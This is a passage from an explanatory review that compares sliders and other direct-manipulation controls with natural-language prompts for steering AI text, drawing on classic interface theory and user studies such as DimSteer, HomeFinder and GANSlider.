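# Direct manipulation controls versus natural language instructions for steering AI systems

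## Steering an AI with words or with adjustable controls

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes in text and produces more text. People usually steer one by prompting, which means giving it instructions in ordinary language. They can also use adjustable controls, such as a slider for tone or a dial that changes the model's internal state. Which method better conveys what a person wants depends on what they want.

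Suppose someone has drafted an email to a colleague who missed a deadline. The facts are right, but the email sounds cold. To fix it with a prompt, the sender types "make this slightly warmer but no longer" and gets a new draft. The greeting may now be overly enthusiastic, or the draft may have gained a sentence hoping the colleague had a good weekend. The sender types a correction, reads the result, and repeats this until the draft is right or the sender gives up.

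The sender could do the same job with sliders in an experimental tool called DimSteer. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026), the paper that describes it, mentions raising warmth while lowering length as one use. The tool shows the draft beside one to three sliders. Each slider has a short label and sample text from its two ends, and its middle position represents the unaltered draft. The sender drags Warmth a little to the right and Length a little to the left, waits about 15 seconds, and opens a view that highlights the changes. If the email is now too warm, the sender moves Warmth halfway back. If there is no Warmth slider, the sender can create one by typing the word into a field, which takes about 20 seconds.

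The sender stated the whole request in a one-sentence prompt, including a condition about length that they might not have been able to express with a panel of sliders. The slider let the sender specify the amount.

### Direct manipulation

The slider belongs to a long-standing style of interface that the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman called direct manipulation, a term he had been using since at least 1981. His August 1983 article, *Direct Manipulation*, examined programs with unusually enthusiastic users, including full-page text editors, the VisiCalc spreadsheet and arcade games, and looked for what they had in common. All of them kept the object of interest in view. Users acted on it by moving or pressing something, with little command syntax to remember. The actions were quick, small and reversible, and their effects appeared at once. Shneiderman's favourite example was driving. A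 driver turns the wheel, watches the scene swing round and corrects the turn. He asked readers to imagine instead having to issue the command LEFT 30 DEGREES, and then another command to check the car's position.

Revising an email by prompt is a little like using a command language, because the user gives an instruction, sees the result and has to give another instruction to correct it. But much of the 1983 argument for direct manipulation was about syntax. A command language rejected anything outside its grammar, whereas a language model accepts any sentence, so that part of the argument mostly no longer applies. Direct manipulation still has the advantage of letting users see the object they are changing, adjust it by degrees and easily undo their changes.

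DimSteer only partly meets the definition of direct manipulation because it takes 15 seconds to respond. Many other AI settings fall further short. For example, a number field on a settings page that doesn't show the draft is a parametric control (a setting with a defined range of values that changes one aspect of what the AI does), but using it isn't direct manipulation.

In *The Xerox Star*, a look back at an early office computer with icons and a mouse, Johnson and Roberts observed that direct manipulation encourages people to think of the computer as a tool, while natural language encourages them to see it as an assistant or coworker. They wondered which people would prefer.

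### The gulfs of execution and evaluation

The usual vocabulary for comparing interfaces comes from the cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1986), in *Cognitive Engineering*. People hold goals in psychological terms, such as an email that feels friendlier, while a machine has only its own mechanisms and states. The gulf of execution is the distance between what a person wants and the actions the system accepts. The gulf of evaluation is the distance between what the system shows and the person's ability to tell whether it did what they wanted. (In *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, Hutchins, Hollan and Norman divide each gulf further, into a semantic and an articulatory distance.)

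Norman divided a person's interaction with a system into seven stages. The person establishes a goal, forms an intention, works out a sequence of actions and carries it out, then perceives the system's new state, interprets it and compares it with the goal. He offered the stages as an approximation and noted that people skip and repeat some of them in practice.

The hardest part of prompting an AI to revise the email is working out what to type. The sender has to notice that the email is too cold, then find words for the change they want and how much of it they want. Psychologists call this recall, which means thinking of an option and naming it without help. A labelled slider requires only recognition, which means picking out an option that is already shown. This advantage disappears when the panel lacks the needed option. For example, a person can type "mention that I was late last month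 too", which no warmth slider can do.

Words for amounts are a weak point of natural language instructions. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) told Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to spend more time on a task, using words such as "slightly" or "substantially", and recorded the share of time the model then set. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all produced 50 percent in all 30 runs for each word, while "moderately" typically produced less, at 45 percent. When the instruction mentioned that the current share was 75 percent, all ten words tested, including "drastically", typically produced 80 percent. When Tabach asked for an exact figure, the model set that figure.

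This result comes from one model on one numerical task, with no human comparison, and people may well fail to distinguish clearly between the same four words. Still, the contrast with exact figures is relevant to the email. The sender can limit its length by writing "at most 90 words", but warmth has no unit, so "slightly" is about as precise as prose can get. A slider provides a scale, but it is arbitrary, and nobody knows what 0.4 of warmth means until they see the draft it produces.

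The gulf of evaluation comes next. With either route, the sender has to read the email to check whether it is warmer by the right amount, whether it is longer, and whether anything else changed. The last check is easy to forget. A slider can have an off-target effect, which is a change that a control causes in something its label does not mention, and written instructions have their own version of this.

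Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measured how closely models follow written instructions. They had models rewrite texts under instructions such as "make this slightly more formal", and scored each rewrite by formula on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. If the four scores are coordinates, the requested change and the actual change are arrows pointing in different directions. For the model that strayed least, Llama-3.3-70B, the part of the actual arrow perpendicular to the request was, in the median case, about 72 percent as long as the whole arrow. The same model missed by more when a request ran against the usual correlations between scores, as in "harder to read but less formal". "Warmer but not longer" may well be such a request, since friendly phrases add words. The study did not test warmth, though,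 and its models date from 2023 to 2025, so current ones may do better.

Like written instructions, sliders can change qualities they aren't meant to control. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) shows an event announcement at several settings of an "enthusiastic" control. The closing sentence has nine words at setting 1 and eighteen at setting 3. This is a single sample, but the same change in length would spoil the email.

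Norman had found this problem in bathroom taps. A bather cares about temperature and total flow, but separate taps control hot and cold water, so making the bath hotter at the same flow means turning both. A single-lever tap fixes this by using one direction of movement for temperature and another for flow. His refrigerator was worse. Its two dials, labelled "freezer" and "fresh food", affected each other, and the owner had to allow 24 hours for the temperatures to settle, by which time the owner had forgotten what the adjustment was. Sliders called Warmth and Length are supposed to work like the single-lever tap, each changing one thing the sender cares about. If moving Warmth also lengthens the email, they interact like the refrigerator's dials.

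### Where a control can act on a language model

In older software, the user chooses each operation, such as deleting a word or drawing a line, whereas the user of an AI system describes an outcome and leaves the operations to the machine. In *Interactive AI Alignment*, Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023) argue that this creates a further gulf, the "process gulf", whenever people want to influence how the machine produces that outcome. Understanding what influence they could have requires a rough idea of how the system generates text.

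A language model, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Large Language Models*, explain in their textbook, predicts the next word from the words before it. (Strictly it predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one.) The text so far, prompt included, enters the network, and the network computes long lists of numbers from it, layer after layer. These numbers are the model's activations. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) spells out the next step: the activations at the final position of the text yield one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

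*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Finally the system draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and starts again.

*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives a toy example in which the text so far is "The dog chased" and the vocabulary has only three words: "cat" with a score of 2.0, "ball" with 1.0 and "car" with 0.1. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which add up to 11.22, so "cat" gets a probability of about 66 percent, "ball" 24 percent and "car" 10 percent. The system will usually write "cat", but about one time in three it will write something else.

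Nowhere in this loop is there a ready-made switch for warmth. A warm email is one in which friendly words came out ahead at many separate draws, and a control has to bring that about from somewhere. There are four places where it can act:

- The prompt text: a widget (an on-screen control such as a slider, toggle or dropdown) adds or rewrites words in the instruction that the model receives.
- The word probabilities: a sampling parameter such as temperature sharpens or flattens them before the draw.
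- The activations: the system adds a steering vector, a direction in the activations associated with a trait, multiplied by a number that the slider sets.
- A separate tool or artifact: the AI makes something with adjustable parts, and the person adjusts those.

Control over the next-word probabilities can be subtler than temperature. *DIAL* (2026), a paper on setting how strongly a model follows an instruction, describes classifier-free guidance, which computes these probabilities twice, once with the instruction and once without it. An adjustable number then scales the difference between the two results.

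The separate artifact is perhaps the least familiar of the four. Terry and colleagues discuss a spreadsheet assistant, built by Liu and others, that turns a plain-language request into code and then into step-by-step pseudocode. The user edits those steps, and the system regenerates the code from them. Users in a small trial found that the steps helped them understand and fix the code.

*Survey of User Interface Design and Interaction Techniques in Generative AI Applications* (Luera, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) offers another way to sort controls, by what the user does: prompting, selecting, adjusting the system and its parameters, or manipulating objects. This scheme is sensible for designers, but it groups most sliders together, and two sliders that look identical on screen can fail for quite different reasons. If a Warmth slider works by adding "slightly warmer" to the prompt without showing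 the user, its effect depends on how the model interprets "slightly". A slider that acts on the model's activations doesn't rely on that word, but it may also change the length or formality of the response. Temperature, despite its name, has no particular connection with warmth.

### What "better" can mean

A person who says sliders beat prompts may mean that sliders bring the result closer to a target, take less time, feel like less effort, reveal options the person would not have thought of, or help the person catch more of the system's mistakes. These are separate measures, and sliders can do better than prompts on some and worse on others.

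Mallavarapu and Gu found that sliders did better than written prompts on some measures but not others. Sixteen people each revised five short drafts twice, once with DimSteer's sliders and once with a baseline that accepted only written instructions. Both versions ran on Qwen3.5-4B, a small model. Drafts took an average of 3.2 minutes with sliders and 5.7 with prompts, and the median effort rating was 2 with sliders and 6 with prompts on a seven-point scale. Participants' median rating of their own success was 6 with both. Nine participants felt more in control with the sliders and seven with the prompts, and they split eight to eight on which they would rather use for their own writing.

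Although the sliders were faster and easier, half the participants still preferred to type. The set-up may partly explain this, because the experimenters told people in the slider condition to rely on the sliders, although the full tool also accepts prompts. Several participants asked for both. But one participant who preferred prompting valued having "the freedom to explain what exactly I want", which the sliders' speed does not provide.

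The sliders were most useful for finding options. Fifteen of the sixteen participants said they would not have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt, though all sixteen rated the changes as ones they wanted. One participant wanted the description of a storm to feel more uncomfortable but had no word for that quality, and liked a slider labelled Dissonance.

How close the drafts came to the target is harder to judge from this study, because participants rated their own success and no independent reader compared the finished drafts. The ratings don't show whether equal satisfaction in less time was a real gain or whether people settled for what the sliders offered.

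The study also didn't test whether people noticed errors. Thirteen of the sixteen participants opened the view of changes while using sliders, and eleven did while prompting, but they could still have missed mistakes. Suppose the warmer email tells the colleague that the new deadline is Friday, when it is Thursday. The sender could be happy with the tone, finish in half the time and still send the wrong date.

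Expressing a preference is different from overseeing a system. The sender of an email is the final authority on whether it is warm enough, but a person can be satisfied and still be wrong about whether the date is right or whether an AI agent has deleted the wrong files. Oversight therefore requires more from an interface. Terry and colleagues distinguish verifying an output from understanding it, and note that checking a picture against one's wishes may take a glance, while checking a program can take extensive work. They also stress the ability to step in while a system is running. Norman described a related danger in 1986: a machine that does too much can turn its user into a passive observer, with no control over what it does or how. An oversight interface, meaning a display or control through which a person checks and corrects what an AI system does, has to counter that passivity. A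 control that people find pleasant for adjusting tone may not help with this at all.

Experiments with users show how well people do with a control, but most involve small groups and small models. Measurements on the models show how a control changes the text, but they don't involve users. Interface theory offers predictions that still need testing. Observations of products show which controls companies choose to offer, and a case report shows that something worked at least once.

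## What interface theory predicts

Most of the theory about steering computers with words or controls is older than language models. Researchers were comparing the mouse with typed commands, and some thought a computer that could hold an ordinary conversation was a long way off. Much of their work still applies because it concerned what people find easy to express and check.

### Distance and direct engagement

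Shneiderman had listed the features that well-liked programs shared. In *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (1985), Hutchins, Hollan and Norman asked why those features make a program feel direct, and why the same programs can become tedious. They proposed that an interface feels direct when it takes little mental effort to use, and that this effort depends on the distance between the user's thoughts and what the interface requires. On this account, how direct an interface is depends on the task.

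Semantic distance, one of two kinds of distance in interface theory, is the gap between what a person wants to say and the meanings the interface offers. "Say" is used broadly here and includes actions such as turning a steering wheel. The distance depends on whether the person can express the wish at all and whether they can do so concisely. If an email sounds cold, a Warmth slider offers almost exactly the right meaning. If it sounds like a manager addressing a subordinate, the sender may have to combine three sliders, and even then may not get the right result. A prompt can express both complaints, but it is awkward to specify in words how much warmer the email should be.

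Semantic distance also affects how easily people can read the result. In one of the paper's examples, an operator wants to control how fast the water in a tank is rising, but the gauge shows only the current level, so the operator has to watch it for a while to work out the rate. A second gauge that displays the rate removes that work. A draft of an email is like the first gauge, because a sender who wants to know how much warmer the email has become must remember the previous draft and compare the two.

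Articulatory distance is the gap between an expression's meaning and its physical form. Writing "looooong" instead of "long" narrows the gap slightly, because the stretched word resembles length. Sliders have a similar resemblance, since a bigger movement produces a bigger change, whereas the forms of the words "somewhat" and "considerably" don't show which is the larger amount.

"Direct Manipulation Interfaces" compares a piano with a violin. The piano is more direct for playing middle C, because the player only has to find one key, while a violinist has to put a finger in exactly the right place. But the violin is more direct for playing a piece expressively, with vibrato and other subtle changes of pitch, and the pianist can complain of a machine that "throws hammers at strings". The directness of AI controls could also depend on the task, so a button marked "friendlier" may be ideal for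 a routine email but useless for a condolence letter.

"Direct Manipulation Interfaces" uses the term "direct engagement" for the feeling of acting on the thing itself. An interface built as a model world lets the user act on objects that respond, whereas one built as a conversation has the user describe a world that stays hidden behind an intermediary. Besides short distances in both directions, direct engagement requires output that the user can reuse as input, no unnecessary delay, and an interface that doesn't draw attention to itself. Most sliders for AI text would do poorly on these requirements, not least because the user adjusts a control beside the draft rather than the draft itself.

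Wixon and Good objected that the category was untidy. Commercial systems under the label had both fast and slow responses, and many programs mixed styles, so a single word processor could be an example of both menus and direct manipulation. The complaint is fair, so it is safer to ask how far a given control has each property than whether it belongs to the category.

Practice can also make an interface feel direct. Hutchins, Hollan and Norman quote an expert user of the text editor vi who thinks "delete that word" and finds that their fingers have already typed "dw". The command feels completely direct to this user, though it is still arbitrary. Hutchins and his colleagues warn that judging the system by this feeling credits it for work the user has done. This matters for experiments on AI interfaces, because participants may have years of practice at prompting and ten minutes with the sliders.

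They also conceded several costs:

- A script handles repetitive work better than repeated manual actions do.
- Direct manipulation has trouble with variables, and with the difference between one item and a whole class of items.
- Precision depends on the user's hand, when the system could sometimes supply it.
- An interface that fits one kind of task closely loses generality, so some other tasks become awkward or impossible.

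A subtler drawback is that users adapt to the controls they have. Fitting an interface more closely to people's existing intentions may make other intentions hard to carry out. If the interface also changes how people think about a task, some intentions may never arise. Someone who revises every email with Warmth and Length controls might stop asking whether the email should contain an apology.

### The case for controls

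Controls offer finer adjustment than degree words, and they help people who don't know what to ask for. Cohen and Oviatt (1994), in *The Role of Voice in Human-Machine Communication*, note that menus make the available options clear, which reduces errors in forming commands. This is the advantage of recognition over recall. Users of natural language systems at the time knew that the system couldn't interpret every sentence, but not which sentences it could interpret, a problem Cohen and Oviatt called opaque coverage. The advantage of menus shrinks as the number of commands grows, because designers bury commands in nested menus and users have to remember where each one is.

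Users of a language model have to guess what the model could produce and what they would need to tell it. In *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023) call this difficulty the gulf of envisioning, the distance between a person's initial intention and a prompt that accounts for how the model could produce a good result. They argue that earlier interface research mostly took the forming of intentions for granted. That was reasonable for a control like a Bold button, but a language model takes over most of the later steps, so forming the intention becomes most of the user's work.

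Their example is a retirement toast. "Write a toast for Taylor" will get a toast, probably a generic one. A better prompt would mention that Taylor is a close friend, that the speech should last five minutes and include a joke, and that Taylor plays golf. To write that prompt, the user has to do much of the planning that a human speechwriter would do. Subramonyam and colleagues divide the difficulty into three gaps:

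- The capability gap is not knowing how to set out the task so that the model can do it. A person who asks for a one-page summary of two pages may have no idea which details they want to keep.
- The instruction gap is not knowing how to word the request.
- The intentionality gap is not knowing what to expect of the output. Someone who skipped the planning has little to judge the toast against, and will struggle to say whether the model could do better.

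This analysis is based on cognitive psychology and a look at existing tools, and the models it describes are now old. Newer models may well respond with a question about who Taylor is. But *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still lists the gulf of envisioning as a core challenge, and calls both for interfaces that guide people and for models that understand them better.

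Controls might narrow the gulf by showing possibilities. A person who sees a slider marked Humour learns that humour is adjustable, and the slider's two ends show roughly what the model would do with it. The person may also discover a preference. Paul Slovic and other psychologists of decision-making describe many preferences as constructed, meaning that people form them while choosing rather than simply recalling them. The sender of the cold email probably has no exact degree of warmth in mind, but may know at once which of two versions they prefer when they see them.

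Subramonyam and colleagues cite an early study that is consistent with this, in which artists set up and drew a still life. Those who first rearranged the objects, handled them and looked at them from different angles made drawings that experts rated as more original and better, and they had more professional success years later. The study compared artists who chose to explore with artists who didn't, so it can't show that a tool for exploring would have helped the others.

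People exploring solutions also tend to become fixated on the first one they see, and make small improvements to it when a quite different one would be better. Subramonyam and colleagues raise this as a danger of repeated prompting, but it applies at least as strongly to sliders, which are designed to produce variations on the current draft. Someone who spends five minutes adjusting the warmth of an email may never consider telephoning instead. As a remedy, the paper suggests a tool that asks for missing information with questions such as "who is your audience?", which the user answers in words.

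### The case for language

Don Gentner and Jakob Nielsen admired the Macintosh but, as an exercise, imagined an interface that broke each of its design principles. *The Anti-Mac Interface* (1996) compares pointing at things on a screen to ordering food in a country whose language one doesn't speak, where the diner has to go into the kitchen and point. A diner who knows a little of the language can stay at the table and point at a menu, and one who knows more can discuss the meal with the chef.

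A person can point only at what is present. Gentner and Nielsen list three kinds of things that people can name but not point at: objects out of view, such as all files more than a week old; objects that don't exist yet, such as future messages from one's boss; and objects the person doesn't know of, such as any guide to restaurants in Boston. Similarly, in the email example, "Mention the meeting we agreed to move" refers to something that is nowhere in the draft, so a designer could not have provided a slider for it in advance.

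Language can also express conditions and exceptions. A person can write "if the deadline has already passed, leave it out" or "make everything warmer except the last line". Cohen and Oviatt give the example "If I am late for a meeting, notify the meeting participants", which concerns a future event that may never happen. Direct manipulation offers little support for such rules because an action normally takes effect when the user performs it.

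Gentner and Nielsen point out that the hand and eye limit how precisely a user can set a quantity by dragging a control such as a slider. An instruction in language can specify that one bar of a chart should stay at 37 percent of its neighbour's height, even when the neighbour changes. It can also apply to a whole group, such as a folder of images to be converted. Converting the images by hand means repeating the same steps for each one, and Gentner and Nielsen compare the user doing this to an assembly-line worker who could have been an executive.

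Language also lets people give a single name to a complex group of objects or actions, as Gentner and Nielsen observe. Someone might tell a model that "client voice" means short sentences, no jokes and prices in the first paragraph, and from then on ask only for client voice. Users can also give reasons, which they can't enter in a panel of controls. "She has had a hard month" bears on a message's greeting, its length and whether to mention the missed deadline again, though it doesn't tell the model to change any particular quality.

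Interface theory in the 1990s favored pointing for some tasks and language for others. Cohen and Oviatt expected direct manipulation to work best when the objects are on the screen, the user knows which ones they want, and there aren't too many. They expected language to work best when the set is too large to display or inspect, or when the user has to describe a future action. They report a 1993 study by Rudnicky in which people retrieving information from a database of 240 entries strongly preferred speaking to scrolling, even though speaking took longer overall. Speed was also a poor guide to preference in the DimSteer study.

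*The Role Of Natural Language In A Multimodal Interface* (Cohen, 1992) describes an early system that combined natural language with direct manipulation. Users of Shoptalk, a prototype decision-support system for manufacturing, described objects and times in words, and used direct manipulation to settle things that were hard for language processing, such as what a pronoun referred to.

Language models have strengthened the case for natural language more than the case for direct manipulation. In 1996 Gentner and Nielsen assumed that normal conversation with a computer would remain science fiction for some time, so they proposed a sort of pidgin, with the computer negotiating the meaning of a request as a reference librarian does. People can now converse normally with a model. But the case for language is still a better guide to what people can ask for than to what they will get, because a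 model can understand a condition and still fail to meet it, as the rewriting experiments of Chang and colleagues showed.

### Shneiderman against Maes

In the best-known argument over these matters, Shneiderman debated Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory, who built software agents, at two conferences in early 1997. Maes used "agent" to mean a program that learns a person's habits and interests, takes the initiative and keeps working while the person does something else. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debates.

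Shneiderman wanted users to understand what they saw, predict what their actions would do, and take responsibility for the results. He showed FilmFinder, which displayed about 1,500 films as points on a chart. Users narrowed the selection by dragging sliders, for example to exclude long films, and the display updated within a tenth of a second. He also showed a chart of young offenders' cases with an unexpected line of points across it. His team suspected a bug, but the points turned out to be drug arrests all made on the same day. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every pattern a person might notice.

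Maes replied that he had chosen well-structured problems and trained users, whereas the web was vast, disorganised and always changing, and most of its users were not professionals. "We cannot just add more and more sliders and buttons," she said. She argued that people with too much to do have to delegate, and said she would rather not repair her own car even if it had a perfect interface. A user of Kasbah, her system for selling second-hand goods, could tell it to ask $12 for a CD, accept no less than $9, take up to two months, and bargain hard until near the end.

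Maes accepted that delegation means giving up some control, and she had deliberately worked on problems where mistakes do little harm, such as suggesting the wrong web page. Shneiderman later gave a small example of a mistake. Maes had cited his autofocus camera as a kind of agent, but when a colleague used it to photograph the debate, most of the pictures were out of focus because the camera had focused on the poster behind the speakers.

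The debate was about who should make the decisions, though people sometimes recall it as a contest between sliders and conversation. Maes said that most agents didn't use natural language, and both speakers were doubtful about speech. Delegation doesn't require natural language. Kasbah's users, for example, delegate by setting price limits, which are parameters. An instruction can also be in natural language and delegate almost nothing, as with "replace 'regards' with 'best wishes'". A prompt to a language model usually states a wish in words and leaves most of the decisions to the model. Someone who asks for a warmer email, for instance, lets the model choose every word.

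By the end, Maes and Shneiderman largely agreed. Maes called agents and direct manipulation complementary, and said that users must be able to understand an agent and bypass it. Shneiderman accepted adaptive algorithms beneath an interface that users could predict. Horvitz took up the same compromise in a paper on combining automated services with direct manipulation, using Lookout, a system for scheduling meetings, as his example. None of this settled which approach helps people more, and Shneiderman closed with a plea for studies of real users doing real tasks.

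### A worked example

Some arithmetic shows why controls and language could each work better. Suppose a Warmth slider has 100 steps, and the sender couldn't say in advance which one would suit them best. The tool shows the draft at step 50. The sender finds it too cold, which rules out the lower half, and tries step 75. Each judgement that the draft is too cold or too warm halves the remaining range, so seven judgements are enough to find the best step, because 2⁷ is 128, which is more than 100.

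Now suppose the sender has only five degree words, from "barely" to "extremely", and the model spaces them evenly. Each word covers a band of 20 steps. If the model aims for the middle of the band, the draft may be about 10 steps off, and repeating the word won't bring it closer. The sender could instead type "halfway between the last two drafts" and run the same search in prose. That works only if the model can hit the halfway point, and Tabach's experiment with degree words suggests this isn't a safe assumption.

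The slider's advantage is probably smaller than this. If the sender can't distinguish drafts less than 10 steps apart, the scale has only about ten useful levels. Four judgements will then find the best one, and the sender will hardly notice if the prompted draft is off by 10 steps. The sender would also wait 105 seconds for seven drafts at DimSteer's 15 seconds per change, compared with less than a second at FilmFinder's speed, and would have to read all seven in either case. The method also assumes that the text gets steadily warmer as the slider moves, which a designer would have to check.

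The balance shifts when there are several qualities to adjust. Five sliders of seven steps each, say for warmth, length, formality, directness and detail, have 7⁵ = 16,807 possible settings, and viewing them all at 15 seconds each would take 70 hours. If the sliders are independent, the sender can set them one at a time with three judgements each, or 15 in all. But if Warmth also lengthens the email, the sender will have to readjust Length, and perhaps then Warmth again.

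The sender can skip most of this by writing a sentence. "Write it as you would to a friend who is having a hard week" implies something about all five qualities. If it narrows each of them to two neighbouring steps, only 2⁵ = 32 settings remain, and five more judgements are enough to choose among them. If the sentence leads to the wrong range of settings, the sender can try another.

### Five predictions

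The theory and the arithmetic together suggest where each method should win. Experiments could contradict any of these predictions.

1. **Amounts without units.** When people adjust one visible quality that has no natural unit, such as warmth, they will get closer to a target in the same time with a slider than with prompts. For a quality that they can state as a number, such as word count, the slider will have little or no advantage.
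2. **Unformed wishes.** People who start with only a vague aim will find changes on a panel of controls that they want but wouldn't have asked for. People who start with a detailed plan will gain much less. If both groups gain equally, recognition is probably not the explanation.
3. **Conditions, exceptions and absent things.** Prompts will win on tasks that depend on these, and adding more sliders will not close the gap.
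4. **Many qualities at once.** As the number of qualities to change grows, prompts will overtake sliders in reaching an acceptable result. A sentence followed by a few slider adjustments will do better than either method alone.
5. **Delay and off-target effects.** A slider's advantage will shrink as users wait longer for each result, and as the slider changes more things that its label doesn't mention. If slow sliders with large side effects beat prompts by as much as fast, clean ones do, then the theory has the wrong explanation for why sliders help.

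## Slider experiments before chatbots

Shneiderman ended his debates with Maes by asking for studies of real users doing real tasks. He had already co-written a study fairly close to that, which compared sliders, typed English and paper listings as ways to find a home. The sliders did best on most tasks, partly because programs of the time understood English poorly.

### Finding a home

*The Dynamic HomeFinder* (Williamson and Shneiderman, 1992) compared three interfaces for searching 944 imaginary homes around Washington, D.C. Eighteen psychology students used all three to answer five types of question. HomeFinder showed each home that met the current criteria as a yellow dot on a map. Students set the criteria with sliders for quantities such as price and buttons for features such as a garage, and the dots changed as they dragged the sliders. Q&A, a commercial program from Symantec, turned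 typed English questions into database queries and listed the matching homes. The third interface, on paper, listed all the homes three times, sorted once by cost, once by number of bedrooms and once by neighbourhood.

Williamson and Shneiderman illustrate how the map worked with a new professor looking for a house. She sets a maximum price of $140,000, sees that this eliminates too many homes, and raises it to $220,000 with one movement of the slider. She learns from her mistake what houses cost in the area.

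In the experiment, students took the following average times, in seconds, to reach a correct answer:

| Question | Sliders and map | Typed English | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the cheapest apartment cost? | 46 | 93 | 31 |
| Which neighbourhood has the most expensive houses? | 73 | 93 | 98 |
| Which is the cheapest house that meets several conditions? | 58 | 145 | 125 |
| Is there a trend in house prices across the area? | 125 | 228 | 193 |
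| Which two homes are bargains for their size? | 59 | 190 | 136 |

The differences were statistically significant for every question except the one about neighbourhoods. Williamson and Shneiderman write that the sliders beat both alternatives on all but one task, but in their table paper was fastest for finding the cheapest apartment, presumably because one of the listings was already sorted by cost. The sliders had their largest lead over typed English on the bargains question, where students had to notice homes that broke a pattern. Their lead on the trend question is probably understated, because each attempt had a four-minute limit and more than half the students ran out of time with typed English, compared with one with the sliders.

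Students also liked the sliders most, giving them an average score of 110 out of 140 on a satisfaction questionnaire, compared with 84 for paper and 68 for typed English.

The clock ran until a student gave the right answer, so these results reflect mistakes only as extra time. Williamson and Shneiderman also describe the mistakes. Someone who typed "What is the cheaper house?", meaning the cheapest, got a list of every house below the average price. Students wrote "and" when they meant "or", and asked for more than five bedrooms when they wanted five or more. They made many typing errors, and had to retype the whole question to correct one. Yet nine of the 15 questions would have worked if the students had copied them from the question sheet.

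A current language model would cope with nearly all of this, so the times for typed English are weak evidence about prompting today. But one of the students' difficulties may remain. Q&A often displayed the correct answer, but students failed to recognise it because they weren't sure they had asked the right question. A few students asked in several ways and answered only when the results agreed. Nobody expressed this doubt about the map or the paper listings. A person who asks a chatbot for the cheapest house and gets one address has much the same problem, since a single address doesn't show which houses the chatbot considered.

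The experiment also changed the display along with the controls. The sliders came with a map, while Q&A showed only text, which some students found hard to read. A program that accepted typed questions and showed its answers on the map might have done much better, particularly on the trend question, so it's unclear how much of the advantage came from the sliders themselves.

HomeFinder was also better suited to the task than Q&A, a general product, because the researchers had built it for this database. Adding another criterion to HomeFinder, such as the local crime rate, would have required significant reprogramming. Language systems also had to be adapted to particular applications, and Walker, Nelson and Stenton proposed a methodology for this in *A Case Study of Natural Language Customisation*.

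### Where typed English did better

Long (1994), in *Natural Language as an Interface Style*, reviews a 1989 study in which typed English worked better than menus. Napier and colleagues gave people spreadsheet problems to solve using either menus or commands typed in English with a restricted vocabulary and grammar. Significantly more of the people who typed English solved the problems, and they were more satisfied with the program. Their advantage grew as they gained experience.

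Napier and colleagues had two possible explanations. English-like commands may have been easier to remember than the menus, or the program's use of context may have helped by letting people give one fairly general instruction instead of a series of detailed ones. They warned against assuming that the result would hold for harder problems, more experienced users or other kinds of software.

The second explanation would account for much of the difference from HomeFinder. To find the cheapest house with five bedrooms and a garage, a student needs only a few settings, each with its own slider or button. The student can make them in any order and see the effect of each on the map. A spreadsheet problem may require several operations in sequence, which someone using menus has to find and carry out. Someone writing in English can describe the result and leave the steps to the program. This fits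 the theory that language works better when no single control matches what the person wants.

The comparison is imperfect because Napier's participants used menus, which lack the continuous movement and instant display that made HomeFinder quick. Well-designed sliders might have beaten typed English on the same spreadsheet, though it's unclear whether anyone could have designed them.

Williamson and Shneiderman acknowledged that their slider interface had trouble with negations and with alternatives, such as a home with either a garage or a fireplace. It needed data with a natural order and became awkward when there were many fields to search. They thought sliders showed clear promise for maps, but concluded that for text "the problems outweigh the benefits". They were writing about searching text, long before a model could rewrite a paragraph to a chosen level of formality.

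Neither experiment separates the limits of language from the limits of the programs that interpreted it. Researchers could do that with the Wizard of Oz technique, in which participants believe they are typing to a computer while a hidden person carries out their requests. Whittaker and Stenton used it in *User studies and the design of Natural Language Systems* to find out what people need from a language system during a real data-retrieval task. They argued that earlier evaluations had neglected to test systems in the context of their use.

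In one such experiment, which Long also describes, people created graphs by typing requests in English, and only some of them saw the formal command that corresponded to each request. Those who saw the commands made significantly fewer ambiguous requests and quickly began to imitate the commands' syntax. If people adapt their wording when they can see how the system interprets it, then part of the difficulty with language is a lack of feedback, which a designer can supply without adding sliders. However, Q&A restated each question as a structured query for users to confirm, and they still struggled.

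### Adding sliders to an image generator

HomeFinder's sliders filtered a fixed set of homes by familiar attributes, such as the number of bedrooms. A slider on a generative model changes the model's output, and its meaning may be much less clear. *GANSlider* (Dang, Mecke and Buschek, 2022) studied how well people use such sliders and how many they can manage.

They used StyleGAN2, a model that turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture of a face. Changing the numbers in a particular direction changes the face, perhaps making the hair longer or turning the eyes. Suppose *w*₀ is the list for the starting face, *v*₁ to *v*ₙ are directions, and *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the positions of the sliders. The face on the screen then comes from

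*w* = *w*₀ + *s*₁*v*₁ + *s*₂*v*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*v*ₙ.

For each task, the software picked a random position for every slider and generated a target face from those positions. Participants saw the target beside the picture they were editing and tried to match it by moving the sliders, which ran from −5 to 5. In a one-slider task with a hidden position of −2.2, for example, moving the slider to −2.2 reproduced the target exactly. The researchers could therefore measure how far each person ended up from the right answer, which isn't possible when people revise a draft to suit their own taste.

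The sliders had no labels. An automatic method picked the directions along which the model's internal numbers varied most, so a slider didn't necessarily correspond to anything a person would name. One slider might change both hairstyle and skin tone.

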